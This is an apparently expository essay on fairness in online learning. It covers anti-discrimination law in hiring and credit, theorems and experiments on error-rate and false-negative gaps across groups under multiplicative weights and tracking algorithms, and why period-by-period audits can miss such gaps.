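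In US hiring, the main statute is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. It prohibits employers with at least fifteen employees from refusing to hire anyone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer violates it even if the trait was only one of several motivating factors. The statute also bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoff scores on the basis of these traits. If two of the firm's experts were the same test with different pass marks, a learner that followed one for men and the other for women would be using different cutoff scores by sex.

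An employer that ignores the groups can still violate Title VII if a practice that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then has to show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Employers therefore have a reason to compare outcomes by group, and the bans on using group membership in decisions don't prevent them from doing so.

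The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. This rules out using a separate learner for each race or sex in ordinary lending.

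Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that applicants aged 62 or older don't lose points for their age. The official commentary discusses lenders that use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, which is close to running one copy of the learner per age group. A lender that gives older applicants their own narrower scorecard must make sure the system doesn't count their age against them.

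Lenders can also consider a protected trait when deciding who is eligible for a special purpose credit program, which is meant for people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. But the CFPB narrowed this exception in April 2026. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected traits to decide who is eligible, according to the law firm Venable in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

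Under the same amendments, which took effect on July 21, 2026, Regulation B states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", so a neutral practice with unequal results is discrimination under the Act only if the lender uses it as a deliberate proxy for a protected trait. On this reading, a lender could not use one learner per race to close an FNR gap, and a lender that ignores the groups would not break the Act by leaving the gap alone. It is unclear whether courts will accept this reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

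Even in credit, lenders have some room to check for discrimination. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* rule of 2003 kept a general ban on asking about applicants' characteristics for loans other than mortgages, but made an exception for lenders that want to test themselves. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of a voluntary self-test privileged if the lender takes corrective action. The lender still may not use the data to evaluate applicants.

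Checking gives the firm the groups of past applicants, but the first theorem still applies to a learner that has this information. To avoid it, the learner would need to use the current applicant's group, which US rules on hiring and credit generally forbid. After a check, the firm can still change how it treats everyone, for example by following $h_u$ throughout, but then it gives up the regret guarantee.

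*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, lets more organizations use sensitive personal data to correct bias in AI systems. It adds an Article 4a to the EU's AI Act, replacing a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or put them on the market. These providers may exceptionally process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a gives the same permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The text specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which would describe many online learners.

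The organization may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must restrict and document access, may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These terms suit a check better than a permanent copy of the learner for each group, which would require data on every applicant's group for as long as it ran. The article permits "correction" as well as detection, but only as an exception to the rules on handling sensitive data. It does not itself authorize a firm to apply different standards to different groups.

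Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Article 4a allows organizations that only use such systems, and everyone dealing with other kinds of AI, to look for bias in this way but does not require them to.

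## Is there a measure of fairness that the learner can preserve?

The learner can preserve equalized error rates, which require only that the firm make the same share of wrong decisions in each group. Blum and colleagues proved that if every expert has the same error rate in both groups and the groups are large enough, the firm can keep the learner's error rates in the two groups within any chosen distance $\alpha$ of each other by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group.

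### Never much better than the best expert

Let $\hat L_g$ be the learner's total loss on group $g$, and $L^*_g$ the loss of the best expert for that group. For a learning rate below 1/2, each copy satisfies

$$(1-4\eta)\,L^*_g\;\le\;\hat L_g\;\le\;(1+\eta)\,L^*_g+\frac{\ln d}{\eta}.$$

The right-hand side is the usual guarantee, applied to one group. The left-hand side means that the copy can't do much better than the best expert either.

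This lower limit also comes from tracking the sum of the weights. No expert ends with more weight than the best one, so the final sum is at most $d(1-\eta)^{L^*_g}$. Each round multiplies the sum by at least $1-\eta(1+\eta)\hat\ell$, where $\hat\ell$ is the learner's loss in that round. The learner's total loss must therefore be large enough to bring the sum down to its final value, and taking logarithms gives the factor $1-4\eta$.

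A slightly different estimate removes the $4\eta$. Because $(1-\eta)^x$ is convex in $x$, each round multiplies the sum by at least $(1-\eta)^{\hat\ell}$, so its final value is at least $d(1-\eta)^{\hat L_g}$. Comparing this with the upper bound on the sum gives $\hat L_g\ge L^*_g$. This is the known fact that regret is never negative when the learning rate is constant.

Each expert has the same error rate in A as in B, so the best expert's error rate, $e^*$, is also the same in both. Dividing the two-sided bound by the size of each group then limits the gap between the learner's error rates to

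$$5\eta\,e^*+\frac{\ln d}{\eta\,n},$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller group. Blum and colleagues set $\eta=\min(\varepsilon,\alpha/6)$, for any $\varepsilon$ below $\alpha$. The first term is then at most $5\alpha/6$, and the second is at most $\alpha/6$ once the smaller group has $6\ln(d)/(\eta\alpha)$ members. The $\varepsilon$-approximate regret is at most of order $\ln(d)/\varepsilon$ times the number of groups.

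For two experts and a permitted gap of five percentage points, a learning rate of $\eta=\alpha/6$ requires about 9,980 members in each group. The sharper lower limit replaces $5\eta e^*$ with $\eta e^*$, so the firm can use a learning rate of $\alpha/2$ and needs only about 1,110 members per group.

With a fixed learning rate, ordinary regret may keep growing in proportion to the length of the run. To prevent this, the firm would have to match each copy's rate to the size of its group, which it doesn't know in advance. Guzmán and colleagues avoid this problem by using a rate that falls as more members of the group arrive. The gap is then at most $1.5\sqrt{\ln(d)/n}$, or 1.4 percentage points for two experts and groups of 8,000. If the experts' error rates match after every round, this bound on the learner's gap also holds after every round.

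### Which experts have equal error rates?

An expert can have equal error rates across groups in one stream of applicants but not in another. The always-negative expert $h_n$ misclassifies exactly the qualified people, so its error rate in each group equals that group's share of qualified people. In the two-phase stream, that share is one half for both groups, and the theorem applies. If 60% of A and 40% of B were qualified, $h_n$ would have unequal error rates.

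Equalized odds doesn't guarantee that an expert passes. Suppose an expert has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 30% in both groups. It errs on 18% of a group that is 60% qualified, but on 22% of a group that is 40% qualified. (*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) has a proposition that equalized odds always implies equal accuracy. This is true only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the FNR equals the FPR.)

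Even if each expert's error rates differ by up to $\kappa$ between groups, the same analysis shows that the learner's gap is at most $\alpha+\kappa$. For the expert just described, $\kappa$ is four points, so a firm that aimed for a gap of five points could end up with nine.

### Why the argument fails for false negatives

On the two-phase stream, separate copies give both groups an error rate of 25%, as the theorem guarantees, but FNRs of 25% and 50%. Each copy's weights depend on every error, whereas the FNR counts only errors on qualified people, so the two-sided bound doesn't apply to the FNR.

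The firm could update the weights using only false negatives. The theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, so the firm could assign a loss of 1 to a false negative and 0 to a false positive. The two-sided bound would then apply to false negatives alone, and dividing it by the number of qualified people in each group would give nearly equal FNRs. On the two-phase stream, both would be about 25%. But the learner would no longer have any guarantee about its total errors, and if $h_p$ were among the experts, the learner would eventually accept practically everyone.

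### One copy for everyone

Running a separate copy for each group is essential. Blum and colleagues considered learners whose probabilities depend only on the difference between the experts' total losses. Examples include multiplicative weights and "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to the totals and follows the expert with the lowest result. If the firm runs one such learner for everyone and ignores the groups, the gap in error rates can be arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

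Their proof uses four phases of equal length, in each of which one expert is always right and the other always wrong. With $h_n$ and $h_p$ as the experts, 16,000 applicants and $\eta=0.05$, multiplicative weights makes these errors:

| Rounds | Group | Labels | Expert that is right | Learner's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,000 | A | All unqualified | $h_n$ | 14 |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | B | All qualified | $h_p$ | 3,987 |
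| 8,001 to 12,000 | A | All qualified | $h_p$ | 14 |
| 12,001 to 16,000 | B | All unqualified | $h_n$ | 3,987 |

In the first phase, the learner soon settles on $h_n$, which ends the phase with 4,000 fewer errors than the other expert. The other expert takes the whole second phase to catch up, so the learner keeps rejecting people from B almost until the end of that phase. The experts are level again at the halfway point, and the same thing then happens with their roles exchanged.

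Each expert is wrong about exactly half of each group. The learner makes about 8,001 errors, one more than either expert, yet its error rate is 0.3% in A and 99.7% in B. (The published proof matches each person from B with the person from A who applied a quarter of the run earlier. The leads actually match in reverse order, so the last person in the second phase belongs with the first few in the first phase. The conclusion is the same.)

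Here an adversary chooses the order of the groups, but the two-phase stream produces a smaller gap with random arrivals. On that stream, the idealized group-unaware learner errs on 37.5% of A and 12.5% of B, although $h_n$ and $h_u$ each have equal expected error rates in the two groups. When $\beta$ is close to 1/4 and the run is long, every group-unaware learner with vanishing regret has error rates close to these. So ignoring the groups rules out equal error rates as well as equal FNRs.

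### Learners that keep up with change

The theorem for separate copies also depends on which algorithm the firm runs in each copy. It applies to multiplicative weights because that algorithm can't do much better than the best single expert. Many newer algorithms are designed to do better by competing with the best sequence of experts, for example one that follows $h_p$ for a time and then switches to $h_n$.

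Herbster and Warmuth (1998) developed algorithms for this purpose in *Tracking the Best Expert*. Like multiplicative weights, they keep only one weight per expert. Their extra loss depends on the number of switches, the number of experts and the loss of the best sequence, but not on the length of the run.

Blum and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this kind can produce a gap in error rates arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points, even if each group has its own copy. The proof only requires that the algorithm can compete with sequences that switch experts once. In their construction, everyone from group A applies first. For each of these people, the adversary makes the expert that the learner favours wrong and the other expert right, so the learner's loss is at least 1/2 each time.

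B's applicants follow in two blocks. $h_n$ is wrong about everyone in the first block and $h_p$ is wrong about everyone in the second, and each makes as many errors as it did on A. Each expert therefore has the same error rate in both groups. But someone who followed $h_p$ through the first block and $h_n$ through the second would make no errors on B, so a learner that tracks the best expert makes very few.

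With 8,000 people in each group and $\eta=0.05$, the adversary alternates the labels in A. Adding the fixed-share step, again with a fraction of 1/16,000, turns multiplicative weights into a tracking algorithm:

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either expert alone | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Separate copies, multiplicative weights | 4,051 | 4,000 | 8,052 |
| Separate copies with fixed share | 4,051 | 150 | 4,201 |

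Multiplicative weights has an error rate of 50.6% in one group and 50.0% in the other. Adding fixed share nearly halves the total number of errors, but it lowers only the second group's rate, to 1.9%, and leaves the first group's at 50.6%.

The adversary doesn't need to react to the learner. If A's labels were coin tosses, no learner could expect an error rate below 50% there, and B's two blocks would still be easy to follow. The learner can do better on B because B's labels have a pattern over time, which A's lack. An expert's error rate over the whole run doesn't reflect this difference, so the experts can appear equally accurate in both groups.

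Tracking can even improve one measure of fairness while worsening the other. On the two-phase stream with $\beta=1/4$, adding fixed share to the separate copies almost eliminates the FNR gap, but the copies' error rates, which were equal without fixed share, become about 25% in A and 14% in B.

Guzmán and colleagues show that a broad family of algorithms doesn't have this problem. For instance, multiplicative weights with a declining learning rate can make at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln d}$ fewer errors than the best of $d$ experts over $T$ people. For two experts and a group of 8,000 people, that is 37 errors, or about half a percentage point in the error rate.

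But an algorithm can also beat the best fixed choice by a wide margin without being designed to track anything. Guzmán and colleagues give the example of forecasting a yes-or-no event that never happens in the first half of the run and always happens in the second. The best constant forecast is 1/2. A common shortcut replaces each squared-error loss with a linear approximation, and the resulting forecasts beat the best constant forecast by an amount proportional to $T$.

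Research on changing environments is moving towards the kind of algorithm that causes the gap. A learner with low interval regret does well on every stretch of the run, so it too would make few errors in either of B's blocks. Wang and colleagues note that in prediction with expert advice, an algorithm with the best possible interval regret also has the best possible dynamic regret, but they prove that this isn't true of online decision problems in general.

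Statistical parity doesn't conflict with tracking in this way, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Pasteris and colleagues can use fixed share inside their algorithm, which then adapts to changes while keeping acceptance rates equal among the people seen so far. But parity ignores who is qualified. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that it could mean jailing women who pose no danger so that men and women are released at the same rate.

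### Is the better learner less fair?

Measured by equalized error rates, the learner with fixed share is much less fair than plain multiplicative weights. Yet neither group is worse off on average, since A has 4,051 errors with either learner and B has 3,850 fewer with fixed share. To restore equality without helping A, the firm would have to deliberately misjudge about 3,900 more people from B.

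Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) raises it against much of the field, arguing that many fairness measures achieve equality by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off group down. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies it to equal accuracy. Thomsen holds that a difference in accuracy is not bad in itself, and that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes.

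The objection is persuasive for the tracking learner, but it doesn't apply to the four-phase stream. There, a single copy for everyone makes about 8,001 errors, almost all of them in B. Separate copies make the same number of errors in total, but the error rate is 50% in each group. Equalizing the error rates therefore adds errors in A but removes as many in B.

Blum and colleagues want equal error rates because they find it morally objectionable to experiment on one group to improve the service that another receives. That reason fits this second case better. With a single copy, what the learner learns from one group affects how it treats the other, and B suffers as a result on the four-phase stream. With separate copies, no information passes between the groups, so B's good results under tracking don't depend on A.

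A purely harm-based account has some trouble explaining what is wrong with the single copy, since the total number of errors is the same however they are divided between A and B. Thomsen's answer to such cases is that the same mistake can do more harm to members of a vulnerable group. By that reasoning, the single copy would be wrong if B were more vulnerable. If A and B were equally vulnerable, it is less clear what harm-based objection there could be to giving B nearly all the errors.

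### The admissions officer

Blum and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to equalized error rates. In their example, two ethnic groups of the same size apply to a college, and half of each is qualified. A racist official admits everyone from one group and no one from the other. The error rate is 50% in both groups, because the official wrongly admits half of the first and wrongly rejects half of the second. The official therefore satisfies equalized error rates, even though the false negative rate is zero in the first group and 100% in the second.

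The algorithm in the positive theorem can behave in almost the same way. On the four-phase stream, as in the earlier mirrored example, separate copies of the algorithm for A and B have equal error rates, but the false negative rate is 99.7% in A and 0.3% in B, although no one intended to favour B.

They reply that they propose the measure only for some purposes. They think it suits settings where all mistakes are about equally serious, such as speech recognition, recommender systems and online advertising. They also describe a medical setting in which all treatment errors are equally serious. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives a similar justification for equal accuracy, using the example of a diagnostic tool that should work equally well for people of all races and genders.

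Berk and colleagues described this measure a year before the 2018 paper, calling it "overall accuracy equality". They reported that people seldom use it because it doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. They argue that in many settings one kind of error might be twice as bad as the other, so the errors need weights.

Theorem 3, the positive result for separate copies, can accommodate such weights. The firm could assign a loss of 1 to a false negative and 1/2 to a false positive, provided that each expert's weighted loss is the same in both groups. The learner would then equalize the weighted totals. But one group could still have ten false negatives while the other had twenty false positives, so this helps only if people agree that a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive.

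Sources may disagree about whether equal accuracy suits even a single case, such as child protection. Thomsen suggests that a service that flags children at risk might be required to make mistakes equally often about minority and majority families. *Machine learning fairness notions* uses child maltreatment as an example of where equal accuracy is unsuitable, because missing a child in danger does more damage than wrongly flagging a safe one. It is also unclear whether equal accuracy suits online advertising. A person who sees an irrelevant advertisement loses very little, but a qualified person who never sees a job advertisement may lose a chance of work.

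The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Blum and colleagues had similar doubts. One did not find the positive results practically useful, and another thought the measure unrealistic or even unfair in many real situations. A third wanted a case study to show why equal error rates would matter in speech processing or recommendation. Speech recognition is probably the strongest of the proposed examples, because a speaker whose words are transcribed wrongly usually has the same trouble whatever kind of error the software made.

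## What happens on ordinary data?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Blum and colleagues' paper also complained about a lack of evidence. One was disappointed that it had no experiments on real data and rated it marginally above the acceptance threshold. Another wrote that its likely impact was hard to judge because it gave no real example that fits the setting.

Researchers have since run many experiments on fairness in online learning, but most put the people in random order. This spreads each group's qualified people evenly over the run, so any gap that still appears must have a different cause from the gap in the two-phase stream.

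### Experts that are unfair to begin with

Sun and colleagues consider random arrivals more realistic than an adversary, and they designed an algorithm called G-FORCE for that setting. G-FORCE runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each combination of group and label, which makes four copies for two groups, whereas Blum and colleagues run one copy per group. The copy for A's qualified people learns only from those people, so it comes to follow whichever expert misses the fewest of them.

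The firm doesn't know whether a new applicant is qualified, so it can't tell which copy to use. G-FORCE handles this as follows:

1. Someone from A applies. The algorithm uses A's "qualified" copy with probability $q_A$ and A's "unqualified" copy otherwise.
2. That copy draws an expert according to its weights, and the learner follows the expert's advice.
3. The label appears, and the algorithm updates the copy that matches it, even if it used the other one.

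Using the wrong copy causes extra errors. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many, and chooses $q_A$ and $q_B$ so that these errors affect both groups' FNRs equally, and likewise their FPRs, while adding as little as possible to the total. Usually it can't do all of this exactly, so it looks for the best compromise, based on how much weight the firm gives each goal.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the FNR gap, but it is loose at the learning rate they used, 0.35. Even if the effects of wrong copies cancel out, the limit allows a gap as large as 0.68 times the best expert's FNR plus 1.35 times the largest gap of any single expert. If the best FNR is 20% and the experts have gaps of up to 10 points, the limit is 27 points. The regret bound also includes the total loss from using wrong copies, which may keep growing in proportion to the length of the run. G-FORCE therefore lacks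 the guarantee that the 2018 theorems assume.

In the synthetic tests, 10,000 people applied in each run, and Sun and colleagues repeated each test 100 times. There were four experts. Each was always right about one of the four combinations of group and label, and right half the time about the other three. Group A made up 90% of applicants, and 70% of A was qualified. The FNR gaps, in percentage points, depended on how many people in B were qualified:

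| Share of B qualified | One learner for everyone | One copy per group | G-FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 ± 6 | 51 ± 6 | 30 ± 3 |
| 30% | 49 ± 3 | 49 ± 2 | 19 ± 2 |
| 40% | 51 ± 2 | 49 ± 2 | 15 ± 2 |
| 50% | 49 ± 1 | 30 ± 16 | 11 ± 3 |
| 60% | 50 ± 2 | 2 ± 2 | 5 ± 1 |

The mix of applicants explains the first two columns of results. A's qualified people make up 63% of all applicants, so the expert that is always right about them makes the fewest errors overall. It misses none of the qualified people in A and half of those in B. A single learner soon settles on this expert and ends up with its 50-point gap. These experts are far from fair in isolation, and the firm would have had the same gap if it had used the best one from the start.

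With one copy per group, B's copy settles on the expert that is always right about the larger part of B. That expert misses half of B's qualified people if most of B is unqualified, but none if most of B is qualified, in which case the gap disappears. At exactly 50% the two experts tie and which one gets ahead is random, which explains the spread of 16 points. Separate copies can also make the gaps worse. When 30% of B was qualified, they left the FNR gap at 49 points and raised the FPR gap from 2 points to 49.

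The learner can avoid a gap in this design. Suppose that 30% of B is qualified and that in each group the firm follows the expert that is always right about that group's qualified people. The FNR is then zero in both groups and the FPR is 50% in both, which satisfies equalized odds. The overall error rate is 17%, compared with 18.5% for the best single expert and 15% for one copy per group. G-FORCE could follow these experts by setting $q_A$ and $q_B$ to 1. Its 19-point gap results from how it weighs the different aims.

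Sun and colleagues also used three standard data sets: Adult (census incomes), COMPAS (reoffending by criminal defendants) and German Credit (credit risk). The experts were five ordinary classifiers, among them a logistic regression and a decision tree. Sun and colleagues trained them on 70% of each data set and let the remaining people arrive in random order. The FNR gaps were again in percentage points:

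| Data set | One copy per group | G-FORCE | The experts' own gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17 ± 2 | 8 ± 1 | 3 to 21 |
| COMPAS | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 4 | 24 to 34 |
| German Credit | 21 ± 8 | 18 ± 1 | 0 to 77 |

Average regret was at most about one error per hundred people for both algorithms. G-FORCE clearly helped on Adult, where it halved the FNR gap. On COMPAS the improvement was smaller than the spread. On German Credit the smaller group has only about 22 people with a positive label, so one person moves its FNR by about 4.5 points, which is more than the difference between the algorithms. The FPR gaps also fell, from 5 points to 4 on Adult, from 20 to 18 on COMPAS and from 40 to 32 on German Credit, though the last has a spread of about 14 points.

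All six of the learners' FNR gaps lie within the range of the experts' own gaps, so there is no sign here that combining experts created the kind of unfairness it creates in the 2018 proofs.

### Choosing among classifiers and language models

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that has less information and sees only the prediction of the classifier it uses. Each classifier's score is its accuracy minus $\lambda$ times its gap between groups, where $\lambda$ is how much the firm cares about fairness. In the main experiments, the gap is the difference in positive predictions between groups, as in statistical parity.

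The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each classifier's accuracy and for its rate of positive predictions in each group. For each new person, it draws one value from each distribution and uses the classifier whose values give the best score. A classifier with little data has wide distributions, so its score is sometimes high enough for the method to try it again.

Kher and colleagues tested this on seven data sets, with 50,000 people or texts per run and 10,000 runs. The candidates were ordinary classifiers, language models or groups of human labellers. In one test, the candidates were 56 language models that spotted toxic comments. When only accuracy counted, the models that Thompson sampling chose were on average 1.9 points less accurate than the best one, compared with 16.7 points when the models were used in turn. When only fairness counted, their gaps were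 on average 0.5 points larger than the fairest model's, compared with 12.9 points when the models were used in turn. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of the six methods in 12 of the 14 cases where only accuracy or only fairness counted.

These experiments can't reveal an effect of order, because people arrive at random and because the fairness part of the regret averages the gaps of the classifiers the firm uses instead of measuring the gap in the firm's decisions as a whole. With random arrivals, this average is still informative, because the expected gap in the firm's decisions can't exceed it. But on the two-phase stream, a score based on FNR gaps would give a fairness regret of zero, because $h_n$ and $h_u$ each have an FNR gap of zero, even though the idealized learner's decisions have a gap of 37.5 points.

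(A related algorithm by Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025), in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, lets the importance of several fairness measures change over time, but the example is political advertising, where there are no true labels and hence no FNRs.)

### The same people in a different order

Acharya and colleagues came much closer to testing the effect of order, because they ran the same learner on the same people twice, first shuffled and then sorted by group. They generated data on 100,000 imaginary people, about 60% of them "green" and 40% "red". The learner had to predict a number for each person, and the formula used to generate that number differed between groups. The learner fitted a single linear formula to everyone seen so far, and its loss on each prediction was the squared error.

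Acharya and colleagues report the learner's regret for each group and the loss of the group's best formula. Adding the two gives the learner's total loss. In the version of the data where the groups differed most, the totals were:

| Order | Green | Red | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 105 | 191 | 296 |
| All red people first | 216 | 79 | 295 |

Sorting the data so that red came first hardly changed the total loss, but it moved about 111 units of loss from red to green. This change in order alone reversed which group got the worse predictions. With shuffled data, the average loss per person was 2.7 times as high for red as for green, but with red first, it was 1.8 times as high for green as for red.

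While only red people arrive, the learner fits its formula to them and predicts almost as well as red's own best formula. It then uses that formula to predict for the first green people, and the 40,000 earlier observations continue to bias it towards red long afterwards. This resembles the delay in multiplicative weights after the labels change. Acharya and colleagues generated the numbers in four ways, and in all four, sorting multiplied green's regret by about 2.4 and brought red's regret below 1.

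An algorithm with a group-wise guarantee avoided the harm, keeping Green's regret to 1.3 in the shuffled data and 1.4 in the sorted data.

The effect was much weaker in data about real people. Acharya and colleagues sorted the Adult data from youngest to oldest. Total loss fell by about 7% for people aged 35 or under, and rose by about 2% for both people aged 36 to 50 and those over 50. On a data set of medical costs with only 1,338 people, the young did slightly worse when they came first, probably because the learner still had so little data.

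These experiments predict numbers, so they contain no false negatives. The learner also saw which group each person belonged to and could shift its predictions by a fixed amount for each group. Sorting separates the groups completely, unlike the two-phase stream. But the experiments show that low overall regret can coexist with a large transfer of errors from one group to another, and that an ordinary learning method can cause such a transfer without an adversary.

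### Data in their original order

Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) report results for false negatives in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*. They measured the gap in true positive rates, which is the same size as the gap in FNRs, from the start of the stream. Only three of their nine data sets have a time order: loans, crime records from the New York police, and a synthetic stream with five sudden changes. They shuffled the other six.

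An online learner that ignored fairness had gaps between groups of about 5 points on the loans, 5 on the synthetic stream and 1 on the crime records. The crime figure means little, because the learner missed 94% of the felonies it was supposed to identify, leaving almost no room for a gap. The three largest gaps were 28 points on COMPAS, 19 on Adult and 15 on another census data set. All three data sets were shuffled, and random order can't have caused the gaps.

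This comparison is rough, since the data sets differ in much more than their order. A better test would shuffle the loans and rerun the same learner on them. If the gap shrank, the order would explain the difference. Iosifidis and colleagues don't report such a test.

Their own algorithm, FABBOO, makes up for past gaps. Suppose it has so far accepted 300 of 500 qualified men and 200 of 400 qualified women. To match the men's 60%, it would have had to accept 40 more women. It therefore lowers the pass mark for women to the 40th-highest score among the qualified women it recently turned down. On the loans, this reduced the gap to 1.5 points, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) fell from 68.7% to 66.8%. On the other two time-ordered streams, the gap was below half a point. FABBOO needs each applicant's group to decide, so a group-unaware learner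 couldn't do the same.

Iosifidis and colleagues also tried a version that corrects only for the latest 1,000 people. On the loan data, this version ended with a 12-point gap in the opposite direction, against men. They attribute its poor results to corrections that come too late.

### Ten years of surgery

In the largest study of how gaps develop over time, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then followed the models from 2014 to 2023, both without updates and with updates whenever the predicted risks drifted too far from the actual ones. Each update used data from all patients and applied to all of them at once, much as a group-unaware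 learner changes its treatment of everyone.

A false negative here is a patient whom the model rates as low-risk but who then has the complication. In 2013 the false negative rate was already 14 points higher for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points higher in the pneumonia model, although the pneumonia figure is very uncertain. The difference between Black and white patients was not statistically significant in any model.

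Over the following ten years, the gaps between men and women in accuracy and in the FPR grew in all three unchanged models. Updating the models brought these gaps back to roughly their original size for readmission, slowed their growth for deaths and had no clear effect for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white ones, and updating improved the predictions for both without closing the gap. Updates could also widen a gap that had narrowed. The pneumonia model's risk estimates had become more equally reliable for men and women only because they had got worse for men, and the updates mostly helped men, who had 91% of the operations.

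The unchanged models' FPRs rose for both men and women. A change only in how common complications were can't explain this, because Asiaee and Aryan proved that such a change doesn't affect a fixed model's FPR. The characteristics of the patients without complications must have changed too.

None of these studies isolates the effect of order on FNRs in a deployed system. Davis and colleagues worked with past records, so nobody's treatment depended on their models, and the effects of updating can't be separated from changes in the patients. But their figures allow a rough estimate of the gap that timing could cause. The share of operations on women rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. If it rose steadily and the total number of operations stayed the same, about 45% of the women's operations and 51% of the men's took place in the first half of the period. The updates to the readmission model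 raised its FNR. Suppose the average FNR was 20 points higher in the second half than in the first, and readmitted patients were spread over time like everyone else. The difference in timing would then add only about one point to the women's FNR, compared with the 14-point gap at the start.

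## Would an audit notice the gap, and is it unfair?

An auditor who checks the two-phase stream one half at a time will find no gap in FNRs. With 16,000 applicants and $\beta=1/4$, the idealized learner produces these rates:

| Period | FNR, A | FNR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Second half | 25% | 25% | 25% | undefined | 25% | 25% |
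| Whole run | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

In the first half, nobody from B is qualified, so B has no false negative rate to compare with A's. In the second half, the two groups have the same false negative rate. Their false positive rates also match wherever both are defined. Each half therefore passes a test for equalized odds, even though the whole run fails it badly.

The first half does contain warning signs. An FNR of 100% is alarming even without another group to compare it with, and the firm misjudges half of A and nobody in B. But $h_n$, which rejects everyone, would produce the same error rates on these applicants, so the difference in error rates doesn't prove that the firm treats the groups differently.

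Audit periods rarely line up with the moment when the labels change, so one of them might reveal the gap by luck. Take multiplicative weights with $\beta=0.3$ and $\eta=0.05$, which switches experts about 890 rounds after the change. If an audit covers $W$ consecutive applicants, of whom $b$ arrive after the change, and $b$ is above 890, the gap it finds is about

$$0.7\,(b-890)\left(\frac1b-\frac1W\right).$$

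This is largest when $b=\sqrt{890\,W}$. Even then, an audit of 1,000 applicants finds a gap of less than half a point, wherever the audit starts. The maximum is about 8 points for 2,000 applicants, 20 for 4,000 and 31 for 8,000. A short audit misses the gap because detecting it requires both people who applied before the change and people who applied after the learner had reacted to it.

### A relative of Simpson's paradox

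In Simpson's paradox, a difference between two groups disappears or reverses once the data are split into subgroups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but most of the departments in the example admitted a higher share of women. Men and women tended to apply to different departments. In the two-phase stream, the time of application corresponds to the department.

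This case doesn't match the paradox exactly. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) points out that the paradox strictly requires a reversal within every subgroup. Here the false negative rates are equal in one half and can't be compared in the other, so the gap disappears without reversing.

*Fairness Shields* (2024) studies a related problem, in which software overrides a decision-maker to keep acceptance rates close. It finds that fairness within each period carries over when the periods are joined if the two groups appear at equal rates in every period. The two-phase stream meets that condition for applicants overall, since A and B each supply half of them throughout, but not for qualified applicants, who are the only people an FNR counts. An auditor who checked only that both groups kept applying in equal numbers would therefore be falsely reassured.

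### What the auditor needs to see

To find the gap and explain it, an auditor needs the label, the group and the time of application for every decision. Each omission hides something different:

- Without labels, the auditor has only acceptance rates, which are 25% for A and 37.5% for B over the whole run. Those could reflect a difference in qualifications.
- Without groups, all that remains is that the firm turned down 3,500 of 8,000 qualified people.
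- Without times, the gap of 37.5 points is plain to see, but it looks just like the work of a fixed rule that is biased against A.

A log of the learner's probabilities would also help, because it would show that the learner treated both groups the same on any given day.

Some audits test the current system rather than its past decisions. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor queries a deployed classifier about people from a fixed pool, one at a time, until there is enough evidence to decide whether a gap is within some tolerance. This is efficient for a fixed classifier, but it can't detect a gap caused by timing. Suppose the auditor freezes the firm's learner on a day when it follows $h_u$ with probability $p$. The frozen learner rejects a qualified person from either group with probability $1-p(1-\beta)$, so it would pass the audit on any day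 of the run.

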